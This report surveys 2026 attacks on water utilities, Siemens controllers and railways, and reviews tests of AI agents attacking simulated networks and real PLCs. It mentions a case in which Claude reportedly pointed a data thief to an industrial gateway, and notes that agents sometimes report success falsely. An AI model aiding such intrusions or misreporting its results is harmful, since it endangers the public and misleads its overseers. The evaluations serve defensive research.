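The campaign in the United States that prompted the July advisory began by March 2026. The FBI, CISA and partner agencies attribute it to a group affiliated with Iran, which connected to controllers that their owners had left open to the internet. The group disrupted organisations in government services, water and energy, a few of which suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The agencies compare the campaign with an earlier Iranian one that began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices. The earlier attackers replaced the controllers' programs with malicious ones, which the agencies still find in use.

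The agencies found that in the 2026 campaign the group first copied controllers' program files and later altered or deleted parts of them. A controller's program records how a particular plant works, including which sensor feeds which calculation and where the limits are, so the group was collecting knowledge of its victims' processes. People can collect this knowledge without AI.

The attacks on American water utilities in late July may belong to the same campaign, but investigators had not established this by August. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a group called APT Iran claimed responsibility, and that Minnesota officials did not know whether one attacker was behind all the incidents.

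Cybersecurity Dive counted affected utilities in at least 12 states, more than earlier reports had. The water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, told customers to boil their water, then restored service within a few hours, once tests had found the water safe. In New Jersey, operators temporarily lost remote monitoring or control at two utilities and switched to manual operation without customers noticing. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, according to ASIS International. They disconnected the devices from the mobile network and ran the equipment by hand until they had dealt with the breach.

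The attackers evidently could stop equipment and lock people out of it, but nobody has reported mass poisoning or large-scale destruction of equipment. Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, told Cybersecurity Dive that the attackers were partly after "a fear factor". If so, they may not have tried to do worse, and the mild outcome is weaker evidence that they couldn't.

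The July attacks have not been publicly linked to AI, but the attackers could still have used it, because a controller doesn't record who or what wrote an attacker's script.

### The warning of 19 August 2026

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, the warning mentioned earlier about AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring software. Unidentified attackers were aiming the scripts at a family of Siemens controllers common in factories, power plants and waterworks.

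The scripts can read from the controllers and write to them, including to the programs that run the equipment. The agencies saw both kinds of activity. They think the attackers may have been learning about the sites, testing their tools or preparing a later attack. Some of the targeted controller models are built for safety functions, which makes it more important to keep safety systems separate.

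Overall, the agencies assess that the attackers are probably carrying out long-term reconnaissance "to develop capabilities and prepare to cause operational effects". They improve their scripts by testing them against particular models, and use what they read to understand each site before trying to disrupt it.

The advisory reports no confirmed destructive result. It mentions safety incidents, damaged equipment and long stoppages only as possible results of unauthorised access. It does not name a country or group. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a likely link to the water attacks, but the agencies do not make that connection.

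The agencies nevertheless wrote that the threat was not theoretical. This is consistent with the lack of damage, because an attacker who has written to a controller at a working site has done more than plan. The size of the threat is harder to judge because the agencies did not say how many sites were affected. They also did not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. They may have evidence they can't disclose, but outsiders can't check this claim the way they could check Sysdig's command records from the JADEPUFFER attack.

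Scanning for controllers is common and mostly harmless in itself. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks, which sells network security, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at over 14,000 addresses in 70 countries. Help Net Security reports that attempts to write data came from only one machine. Cato did not establish whether those attempts had any physical effect. The figures cover one protocol and only the traffic that one company could observe, but they suggest that far more people read data from controllers than try to change it.

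### Whether AI supplies the missing knowledge

Cyberattacks that cause physical effects remain rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. If they are rare mainly because few attackers understand industrial plants, an AI agent with an engineer's knowledge could make them much more common.

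Help Net Security cites the Monterrey case, where Claude pointed a data thief to the industrial gateway, and argues that industrial sabotage has been rare because attackers lacked such guidance. In August 2026, Kaspersky ICS CERT similarly forecast that AI tools would apparently soon close the gap between today's ordinary attackers and the experts of the past. It reasons that industrial companies increasingly use AI for their own engineering, so the tools accumulate knowledge that attackers will one day exploit.

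AI models learn from an industrial customer's questions only if the developer trains on them, and business contracts often rule that out. But models can learn a lot of engineering from textbooks, manuals and other public documents. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told TechTarget that such documents could now help "hacktivists or anyone determined enough" to learn about control loops.

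An attacker needs three kinds of process knowledge. The first is the ability to recognise industrial equipment, which Claude showed at Monterrey. The second is knowing how such equipment fails in general, for example what destroys a compressor, and a capable model may well know this from public sources. The third is knowing facts about the particular plant that no public manual contains. For the water tower, the attacker has to know which of the hundreds of numbers in memory is the target level, that a float switch exists, and how often an operator looks at the gauge.

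Dragos' May 2026 assessment of the Monterrey case covers only the first of these, recognising the equipment. Dragos credits AI with reducing the time and expertise the attacker needed, but not with adding any new industrial capability. The word "strike" in the headline of Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) overstates the case, because nothing happened to the water system.

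In its annual industrial security report for 2026, Dragos described several groups that were mapping control loops and taking configuration files and alarm data from their victims. Its researchers said this removed "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. According to TechTarget's account of the report, Dragos was describing the groups' own work inside industrial networks, not the use of AI. If Dragos is right, determined attackers are already overcoming their lack of process knowledge without necessarily using AI.

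In an August advisory, the five agencies, including the NSA and CISA, went further than Dragos, writing that AI-generated scripts were "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools. But an attacker who can use a script to write to a controller doesn't necessarily know what to write. The agencies also describe the attackers as still reading from controllers to understand their targets, which they wouldn't need to do if AI had already given them that understanding.

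Stolen files could change this, because an AI agent that can read a controller's program might explain in minutes what an engineer would need days to work out. The Iranian-affiliated group has already copied such programs from American sites. None of the reports discussed here describes an attacker who used AI in this way and then damaged a plant. The AI's explanation would also contain mistakes, which are hard to catch without a copy of the plant to practise on. Attackers who misunderstand a boiler may find out only when it shuts down and staff start looking for the cause, as happened to the group behind Triton.

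It is also unclear how much of the rarity is due to missing knowledge. Help Net Security describes the wish to destroy a plant as common. But Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals have little interest in physical harm, because they want money and hurting people is bad for business. Governments may hold back for fear of retaliation. An AI agent with perfect process knowledge would change little for these attackers. It would matter more for small political groups that want to cause damage but can't afford engineers.

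An attacker may not need much process knowledge to cause a brief outage. The attackers in Poland shut down a turbine by stopping its controllers, and those in the July attacks on American utilities interrupted water supplies by interfering with exposed devices. AI could make such outages more frequent by speeding up script-writing, even if it never helps anyone destroy a compressor.

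## Attacks on rail signalling and train control

Causing a brief outage takes even less knowledge on a railway than at an industrial plant, because railway equipment is designed to stop trains whenever something goes wrong. A stationary train is usually safe, whereas a water utility that stops its pumps eventually runs out of water. Stopping trains when a fault occurs also makes a collision much harder to cause.

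### The layers of a railway

Suppose a passenger train and a freight train approach the same junction. In the control centre, a traffic management system determines which goes first and requests a route for it. The interlocking allows the route only if the track is clear, the points are locked in the right position and no other route conflicts. The train then receives a movement authority, permission to travel as far as a certain point, through a lineside signal or, on some newer lines, a radio message to the cab. Onboard train protection compares the train's speed and position with that authority and brakes if the driver goes too fast or too far. Radio also carries calls between drivers and signallers. Separate business systems sell tickets and assign crews.

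| Layer | Effect of losing it | Effect of corrupting it |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | Signals stay red, and staff have to authorise each train by hand | Two trains could get conflicting routes, or points could move under a train |
| Movement authority | Trains stop at the end of their last permission, or sooner | A train could enter occupied track |
| Onboard train protection | The train brakes, then continues slowly under special rules | The train might not brake after a driver's mistake |
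| Traffic management | Signallers set routes themselves and trains run late | Trains run in the wrong order, but the interlocking still refuses conflicting routes |
| Radio | Trains may have to stop across a whole country | False emergency calls stop trains, and a forged permission could be dangerous if a train accepted it |
| Business systems | Passengers can't buy tickets, and crews may lack information they need | Bookings and crew rosters are wrong |

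Two breakdowns in 2026 showed how much rail traffic can stop when one system fails. On the evening of 23 June, the digital radio system GSM-R failed across Germany and every train halted. SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reports that engineers fixed it in about 90 minutes and that no evidence of a cyberattack had emerged. In January, systems at a control centre in Catalonia shut down twice within minutes, and a spokesperson for the train operator said that "all traffic lights suddenly turned red". According to The Olive Press' *Travel chaos in Catalonia as 'suspected cyber attack' hobbles train network* (2026), Spain's transport minister called a cyberattack one hypothesis but said that day that he did not know the cause.

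### Why a fault stops trains

Railway engineers design signals to be fail-safe, so that a fault turns them red. One traditional way to detect a train is to run a weak current through the rails of each section of track. The current holds an electrical switch in the position that allows a green signal. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the switch drops and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a power cut also drops the switch, so the railway treats a section it can't check as occupied.

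Digital systems follow the same rule. If a radio message arrives late or fails its validity check, the train treats it as if it had never arrived. An attacker who jams the radio, deletes data or sends nonsense will therefore probably stop trains, whatever the attacker intended.

Causing a collision requires false information that looks valid. If an intruder controls the traffic management system and requests a route into a section where another train is standing, the interlocking rejects the request. The intruder would also have to make the occupied section appear clear or alter the interlocking itself, and many interlockings use two or more computers whose outputs must match. Even then, the driver might see the other train, or a signaller might notice that it had vanished from the display.

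These checks are less independent than they seem. Onboard train protection enforces the permission it receives, so it won't stop a train that has received a false permission that looks valid. At high speed, a driver who sees an obstacle often can't stop in time, and a fully automated metro has no driver. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step towards automation makes safety depend more on software, sensors and communications.

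The tram derailments in Łódź happened because the student's remote control could move the points directly, and the equipment did not check who had sent the command.

A stoppage also does harm because passengers may be stuck for hours, and when staff direct trains by hand, fewer automatic checks catch their mistakes. ITPro's *'Hacking groups have the transport network firmly in their sights'* (2026) cites a KPMG estimate for the British government that a week of disruption from a major attack on the rail network could cost £1.8 billion. About £1.4 billion of that is lost output in the wider economy, a figure that depends heavily on KPMG's assumptions.

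### The strictest safety level

Safety engineers grade protective functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Interlockings and train protection systems commonly have to meet level 4, which limits a function to less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation and covers rates down to one per billion hours. A hundred million hours is about 11,400 years, but a network with 1,000 such functions, each just within the limit, could still have a dangerous failure about every 11 years.

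The hourly rate covers random faults, such as a component wearing out. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for design mistakes, so level 4 also requires strict methods for writing, reviewing and testing the software.

Neither requirement does much to account for a deliberate attacker. Suppose an interlocking has two computers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a wrong answer in any hour (invented figures). If their faults are independent, the chance that both are wrong in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if an intruder installs a malicious update to the software that both computers use, both are wrong at the same time, and the probabilities can't be multiplied because one action caused both errors.

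The Level 4 figure of "once in 100 million hours" is not the chance of a successful attack. A random fault will probably occur when no train is in the wrong place, but an intruder can wait until one is. Attacks also have no stable hourly rate, because an attack may be practically impossible until somebody finds a flaw, and then possible at every site with the same equipment. Level 4 still gives some protection against attackers, since carefully written software probably contains fewer flaws for them to use.

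The industrial security standard IEC 62443 has four security levels, which range from protection against casual misuse to resistance to state attackers, according to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility rail cyber-security certified*. Safety standards grade systems differently, so a system that meets safety level 4 does not necessarily meet security level 4.

### Attacks on business systems and suppliers

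A cyberattack took the website and app of Ukraine's state railway, Ukrzaliznytsia, offline on 23 March 2025. Reuters' *Ukraine state railway says online services partially restored after cyber attack* (2025) reports that the attack hit systems for passenger and freight transport. Ukrainian officials blamed "the enemy", meaning Russia, and Moscow did not comment. Long queues formed at Kyiv's central station, but trains ran as normal, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian Railways partially renews online sales after cyberattack*.

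Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrzaliznytsia restores online services after cyberattack* (2025) describes how staff sold tickets at the counters while engineers set up backup infrastructure in a secure environment and examined the backups. The website and app returned after 89 hours with only basic functions. *Ukrainian railways resume online ticket sales after cyberattack* (Balachuk, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the attack was on its "key operating systems". It is unclear which systems these were, but trains could run without them.

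A much smaller breach stopped trains in Denmark. On Saturday 29 October 2022, criminals got into a software testing environment at Supeo, a supplier to the train operator DSB. Supeo responded by shutting down its servers, which disabled an app that DSB's drivers used on their phones and tablets. Kovacs explains in *Cyberattack Causes Trains to Stop in Denmark* that the app supplied speed limits and information about work on the track, so drivers had to stop when they lost access to it.

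International Railway Journal's *Rail's digital vulnerabilities worry cyber experts* (2023) reports that local services resumed at 1 p.m. and long-distance services recovered the next day. In Reuters' *Danish train standstill on Saturday caused by cyber attack* (2022), DSB's security chief said the attack was an economic crime and had not targeted DSB or the infrastructure.

The Danish signalling was working, but the trains stopped because drivers didn't know the speed limits. This was still fail-safe behaviour, since a driver shouldn't guess a speed limit. The hackers may not have known that any train depended on Supeo's servers. Storing a recent copy of the information on each driver's device might have kept the trains moving.

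Wolmar (2026), in *The threat within and without*, reports a senior British rail manager's view that an internet outage would suspend train services, because the industry uses the internet for essential communications and crew rosters as well as tickets. In August 2026, according to Wolmar, a control centre near Manchester lost power, though not because of an attack. The backup took 90 seconds to take over, long enough to lose data and cause widespread cancellations.

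### False commands by radio

Poland's railways have an emergency signal called radio-stop, which tells every train that receives it to brake. In August 2023, unauthorised people sent it repeatedly. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reports that the signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over one weekend. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. The infrastructure operator, PKP PLK, said passengers were never in danger.

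The old analogue radio could not check who had sent the signal, so the senders did not need to break into anything. Some analysts therefore objected to the word "cyberattack".

It is not clear who was responsible for all the incidents. The Russian national anthem reportedly played over railway radios, and Athar and colleagues class the perpetrators as "hacktivist / state-aligned". Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, one of them a police officer, over three of the signals. A Polish cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a prank. The arrests cover only part of the disruption, so they don't rule out a political motive for the rest, but the evidence for a state operation seems weak.

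The general remedy is a radio system that authenticates commands. But replacing analogue radio with a national digital network can create a new common point of failure, as the German outage showed.

A weakness in American trains is potentially more serious because it could affect the brakes. A device at the rear of a train exchanges radio messages with another in the locomotive and can apply the brakes on command. In July 2025, CISA disclosed in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* that the link's authentication is weak and that an attacker could send false brake commands, either stopping the train suddenly or causing the brakes to fail. A sudden stop mostly disrupts service, but brake failure removes the protection that fail-safe design relies on.

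CISA knew of no public exploitation when it last updated the advisory in September 2025. It also said nobody could exploit the weakness remotely, so an attacker would have to be within radio range of a train. That makes it harder to attack many trains at once from another country.

The flaw is in a protocol that several manufacturers share, so one company can't fix it alone. Siemens told customers in *SSB-065467* that no software fix was planned. The Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, is pursuing replacement equipment and protocols. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years.

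### Claims of access to train control

The clearest claim of an attack on computers that control train movements comes from the Cyber Partisans, a group opposed to the Belarusian government. In March 2022, the group tried to slow the movement of Russian troops towards Ukraine. It claimed to have forced the rail network into manual control, which would delay trains without creating emergencies. International Railway Journal reports that points became inoperable after the hackers encrypted stored data, and that trains were disrupted in Minsk and two other cities.

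Athar and colleagues are more cautious. They list ticketing and operational automation as the systems the Belarusian attackers reached, and treat access to a control channel only as something the attackers claimed to have. The attackers had reason to exaggerate their access, and the railway had reason to play it down.

Athar and colleagues reviewed published incidents and conclude that direct compromise of the safety-critical core remains comparatively rare. They chose the incidents as illustrations and warn that public reporting favours visible disruption, so their review can't show how often such compromises happen. For example, it would miss an intruder who quietly studied an interlocking for a year.

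Attackers can also disable signals without using a computer. In September 2026, suspected sabotage at around 30 places caused signalling failures across much of the Netherlands, according to CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026).

### Security standards and old equipment

Europe's main specification for rail cybersecurity is CLC/TS 50701. It adapts IEC 62443, including its division of networks into protected zones, and ties security work to the procedures that railways already use to show that a system is safe. Work on it began in 2017 and the first edition came out in July 2021, according to a presentation by Benoliel (2023) of the train manufacturer Alstom.

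The standards body CENELEC then offered it as the basis for an international standard, IEC 63452. According to DIN's *Railway applications*, the new standard is meant to ensure that intentional attacks can't reduce a railway system's reliability, availability, maintainability or safety. This addresses the gap that safety levels leave, though a standard can only describe how to assess and limit the risk.

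Under Benoliel's timetable, the international standard was due to be ready by July 2025. In April 2026, EU-Rail's *SP SEC Release Note Cybersecurity Specification V1.1* (2026) gave the end of that year as the date for the final version. *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (2026), an interview from September, still describes Aldegunde, head of railway services at the assurance company DNV, as a member of the group drafting the standard. The European edition is planned for 15 February 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* (2025).

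The equipment changes even more slowly. The European rail industry association, Unife, told International Railway Journal that rail systems can take up to seven years to manufacture and are designed to last more than 30. The EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act of 2022 would have required manufacturers to fix security flaws for five years, at most a sixth of that lifespan. Unife used these figures to argue that the Act should exempt rail, but they could equally support requiring manufacturers to fix flaws for longer.

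Even when a fix exists, installing it may invalidate some of the evidence that the system is safe. The railway then has to repeat part of its safety assessment while the known flaw remains open. In Help Net Security's *Where IT meets OT and railway cybersecurity gets harder* (2026), Aldegunde describes how an operator handles a flaw in a line it can't close. The operator first works out whether an attacker could use the flaw, then how likely and how harmful that would be. If a fix is available, the operator fits it into planned maintenance. Otherwise it can isolate or monitor the equipment, or restrict operations. DNV sells this kind of advice, but an operator seems to have no other options short of stopping the trains.

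Miki Shifman, co-founder of the rail security company Cylus, told International Railway Journal that operators can monitor old networks without changing the safety case. This avoids much of the delay that changing it would involve, but monitoring only raises an alarm and doesn't stop a false command.

### What AI might change

There appear to be no reports linking AI to an attack on signalling or train control, and no published tests of an AI agent on an interlocking or a train protection system. The nearest tests used other equipment. Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells security services, tested AI models on a simulated factory. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) ("Booz Allen warns of extremely fast AI attacks on industrial systems") lists a motor and a robotic arm in that test but no rail equipment.

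The findings about office networks should apply almost unchanged to the ordinary computers on which railways and their suppliers store passwords, tickets and rosters. An agent that can steal credentials or delete databases elsewhere can presumably do so there. The Danish case suggests that such an attack could be enough to stop trains.

Some findings about industrial equipment should also apply to railways. Railways use SCADA to control systems such as traction power, and an agent that recognised an industrial gateway at a Mexican water utility might well recognise one at a railway. If it then helped an intruder cut the power, electric trains would stop. Mistakes by the AI would often have the same effect, because railways respond to most invalid commands by stopping trains.

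An agent's success against an ordinary PLC is weak evidence that it could compromise an interlocking. A pump controller will generally execute a well-formed command to stop the pump, but an interlocking checks each request against the state of the track and rejects unsafe ones. To get an unsafe request accepted, an agent would have to falsify that state or change the interlocking's program, and either would require knowledge of the particular junction's layout and access to specialised equipment. There may be less public documentation for this equipment than for common industrial controllers, though stolen engineering files could supply some of the missing information.

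The same distinction applies to a railway's own agents. If an agent has permission only to request routes, its errors will cause delays, because the interlocking still checks every request. If it also has permission to change the interlocking's software or track data, an error could get past that check.

AI adds least to attacks by radio. The people who stopped trains in Poland needed a transmitter and had to be within range, and a language model can't put an attacker within range. It could help someone who knows nothing about radio build the equipment, but the Polish incidents suggest that getting the equipment was not much of an obstacle, at least for stopping trains.

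## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks and real controllers

Investigators have not publicly described an AI agent that moved from a company's network to its machinery and did damage there. Researchers therefore test agents in laboratories, where they can repeat an attack many times and record every command. They also decide where the agent starts, what it knows, whether anybody tries to stop it and what counts as success, and these choices alone can make two tests of the same model give very different results.

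### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks and defences. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and a complete attack takes seven steps. The agent starts each attempt with a foothold inside the network and must combine several skills over a long sequence of actions.

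AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation a model could use added roughly the same amount to its score, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. An attacker can therefore get further with the same model by paying for a longer run.

No model had completed Cooling Tower until AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. An earlier version of Mythos Preview did worse in AISI's tests, which shows that a model can become noticeably more capable without getting a new name.

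Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones could be luck. The completions do prove that an agent can carry out the attack, which nobody had shown for Cooling Tower before.

The industrial steps also seem harder than the office ones. If all steps on a range were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 98.4% chance of success at each step to complete 32 office steps in a row 60% of the time, but only an 84% chance to complete seven industrial steps in a row 30% of the time. This comparison is rough because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry them.

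### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also gives models shorter tasks that test individual skills, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From each model's results it calculates a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time an expert needs, however long the model takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

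In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

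The test is almost too easy to show the limits of what these two models can do. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. They did so despite a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, whereas AISI allows up to 100 million on the ranges.

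AISI's estimate for earlier models, a doubling time of 4.7 months, is more robust. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from tests of general software work run by METR, a research non-profit. The two organisations use different tasks, so the similar results are some evidence that the growth is not a quirk of AISI's test.

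These results call for caution mainly because the ranges are undefended. An agent that tries 50 wrong passwords on a range loses only a little time, but at a company that monitors its logins, the same attempts might lock the account and lead someone to investigate the machine. AISI says its evidence does not show how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. However, some of the water utilities that attackers disrupted in 2026 were also small and undefended.

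The security company Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 American and Chinese models on intrusions into company networks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos scored 80 and the next model, Grok-4.5, scored 49. Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it had a stolen employee credential. It was the only model that could break in from outside without a credential and take over the domain, the system that manages a company's accounts and computers.

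Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13 on its own, but the ranking changed when Booz Allen combined it with inexpensive attack software. A low score for a model tested alone is therefore only weakly reassuring, because an attacker can add such software too.

Booz Allen also tested defences, and its countermeasures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Tests on undefended ranges can't provide this kind of evidence, but the result needs independent confirmation because Booz Allen sells Guile, a product that implements these countermeasures.

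### PLCBench: from a real controller to a simulated process

An agent that reaches a PLC still has to work out what to change. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026), a test by researchers at two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol, measures how often agents succeed at this. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heating process, a process involving both liquid level and temperature, and a set of four connected tanks. The PLCs ran real control programs, but the tanks and heaters existed only in software, so successful attacks damaged no equipment.

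The agent started with network access to the PLC, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited set of process readings. It was not told how to communicate with this particular PLC, which values in memory controlled the process or what the control program did. It had an hour and at most 100 actions to find out and achieve the goal. Five models each tried all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

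Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so Zhou and colleagues scored each run from network traffic, PLC records and the simulated process, not from the agents' claims. Before the test, they left each combination alone for an hour to check that the harmful state did not arise by itself. They also reached that state with their own script, which showed that it was achievable.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage | Share of the previous stage |
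|---|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 | 49 | 79.6% |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 49 | 74.3% |
| Wrote any data to it | 141 | 1 | 99.3% |
| Wrote to a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 | 97.2% |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 | 83.9% |
| Held the complete harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 | 65.2% |

Of the 240 runs, 75 (31.3%) succeeded. Of the 165 that failed, 98 failed before the agent had read anything from the PLC, five failed after it had read from the PLC but before it had written to a relevant value, and 62 failed after it had written to one. Agents that could read from one of these PLCs could almost always write to it too, because the researchers had deliberately set the PLCs up to accept changes.

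The early failures varied by PLC. Agents read data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the four PLCs. On the third, they found the communication service in all 60 runs but read data in only 12, because they could not set up a working connection in the others. On the fourth, they found the service in only 12 runs but read data in all of those. Each PLC used a different communication method, so the test can't show whether the method, the device or the available software caused the difficulty.

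The later failures depended on the process. In the single-tank process, 25 of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value then held the harmful state. In the process with four connected tanks, 11 of 33 did, because the agent had to keep one tank too full while holding another within a middle range, and changing one affected the other. In the two processes with heating, agents caused an abnormal state in 65 of 70 runs but sustained the full goal in 39. The control program kept correcting the process, as the control loop does in the water tower example.

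### Differences between models and the value of plant data

Success rates varied widely between the models, with an overall rate of 31.3%. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79.2%), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 (31.3%), Kimi K2.7 in nine (18.8%), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in eight (16.7%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five (10.4%). Without GPT 5.5, the overall rate would have been 19.3%. The average is a poor measure of the threat because an attacker can choose the best available model.

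GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but succeeded in all three attempts with only nine. The three weakest models never read any data from the two difficult PLCs in a total of 72 attempts. DeepSeek disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it wrote to a relevant value, but rarely held the harmful state for long enough. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so a low score may partly reflect caution and not only a lack of ability.

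For three of the processes and the two easier PLCs, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs, giving the agents more information about the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loop. Agents found and read from the PLC in every run, with or without the extra information. Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, the share that reached the harmful goal rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). The extra data seems to have helped agents see the effects of their changes. An intruder who can read a plant's measurements may gain the same advantage, which makes the theft of operating data more worrying.

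In another variation, the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common communication method. Agents then changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 57.1% of runs on the real devices. Among the runs that got this far, success rates were similar, at 50.0% with the software version and 54.7% on the real devices. An unfamiliar device therefore delays an agent at the start but doesn't protect the process after that. Zhou and colleagues call such obstacles "friction" and warn operators not to rely on them, because a capable agent can work out the missing knowledge during the attack.

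PLCBench is strong evidence that agents can gain some knowledge of a plant's process by experimenting, but weaker evidence that they could damage a plant. The researchers chose harmful states that the protective logic in the control programs did not fully exclude, so an agent could succeed without defeating that logic. The tests had no operator who might notice the rising level and no defender who might notice the agent's repeated trial messages. The researchers did not measure equipment damage, and 30 seconds in a harmful state would matter much more to some machines than to others.

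### Electrical substations

PLCBench gave agents general-purpose software for communicating with PLCs but no task-specific tools. In *CritBench*, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany measured how much such tools matter. They wrote 81 tasks about digital substations, where computers control and protect the equipment that switches and transforms electricity. Thirty tasks required the agent to find information in configuration files, 30 used recordings of network traffic, and 21 required the agent to interact with emulated substation devices, for example by operating a simulated circuit breaker.

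The best of the five models, GPT-5.1, solved 86.4% of the tasks overall, and the weakest, GPT-5 nano, solved 43.3%. The models were good at reading files but much worse at controlling live devices. With only a general command line, they solved between 25.5% and 60.1% of the live tasks. Special tools that handled the details of substation communication raised this range to between 57.2% and 98.1%. GPT-5.1 had the highest score with these tools, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 improved from 25.5% to 82.4%.

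Keppler and colleagues report that the tools raised the average success rate over all tasks from 58.1% to 77.8%. Their separate figures for the five models average about 65% without the tools and 83% with them. The gain is 18 to 20 percentage points either way, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

The agents' mistakes on live devices suggest why the tools helped. Agents knew the substation vocabulary but often tried to write to values that a device only reports, instead of the ones that control it. They also lost track of the required order of messages, and some kept repeating the same failing command. Better tools can correct much of this without a better model. The runs were also cheap, at a median of three US cents for GPT-5.1, so an attacker could afford many failures.

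CritBench's tasks have a clear goal and mostly take about a minute, so they are much easier to finish than a whole intrusion. The devices were also simulated in software, and a real protective relay may behave differently. A substation also has other equipment that could limit the effect of a false command.

### Where multi-stage agents fail

Short tasks don't show how an early mistake in an attack can cause trouble ten steps later. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor have studied this on a simulated company network. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Adversary*, an early account of their system, that agents completed more tasks when a human expert had written the plan, but still failed often.

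In their September 2026 follow-up, *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues looked more closely at the failures. They used two attack scenarios, both of which began after the break-in and required lateral movement. In some runs an expert supplied the list of subtasks, in others the model wrote its own, and in the rest it received only the goal and had to explore the network. Five other AI models then read the complete record of each run and judged what had held the agent back.

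In the simpler scenario, agents with an expert's plan failed mostly because they wrote commands incorrectly. Agents that planned for themselves failed mostly because of their plans, which often assumed they had something they had never obtained, such as a password that worked on the next machine. In the harder scenario, no agent reached the last three of the expert's ten subtasks.

Many agents also recovered badly after a failure. A typical agent assumed that a password for one account would also open another. When the login failed, it tried the same password with other programs instead of questioning the assumption. In the simpler scenario, the AI judges found no useful change of approach in 5 of 20 judgements when agents had an expert's plan, 15 of 20 when they made their own, and 20 of 20 when they had only the goal.

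In at least one clear exception, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on one way of obtaining passwords, switched to another and completed the attack.

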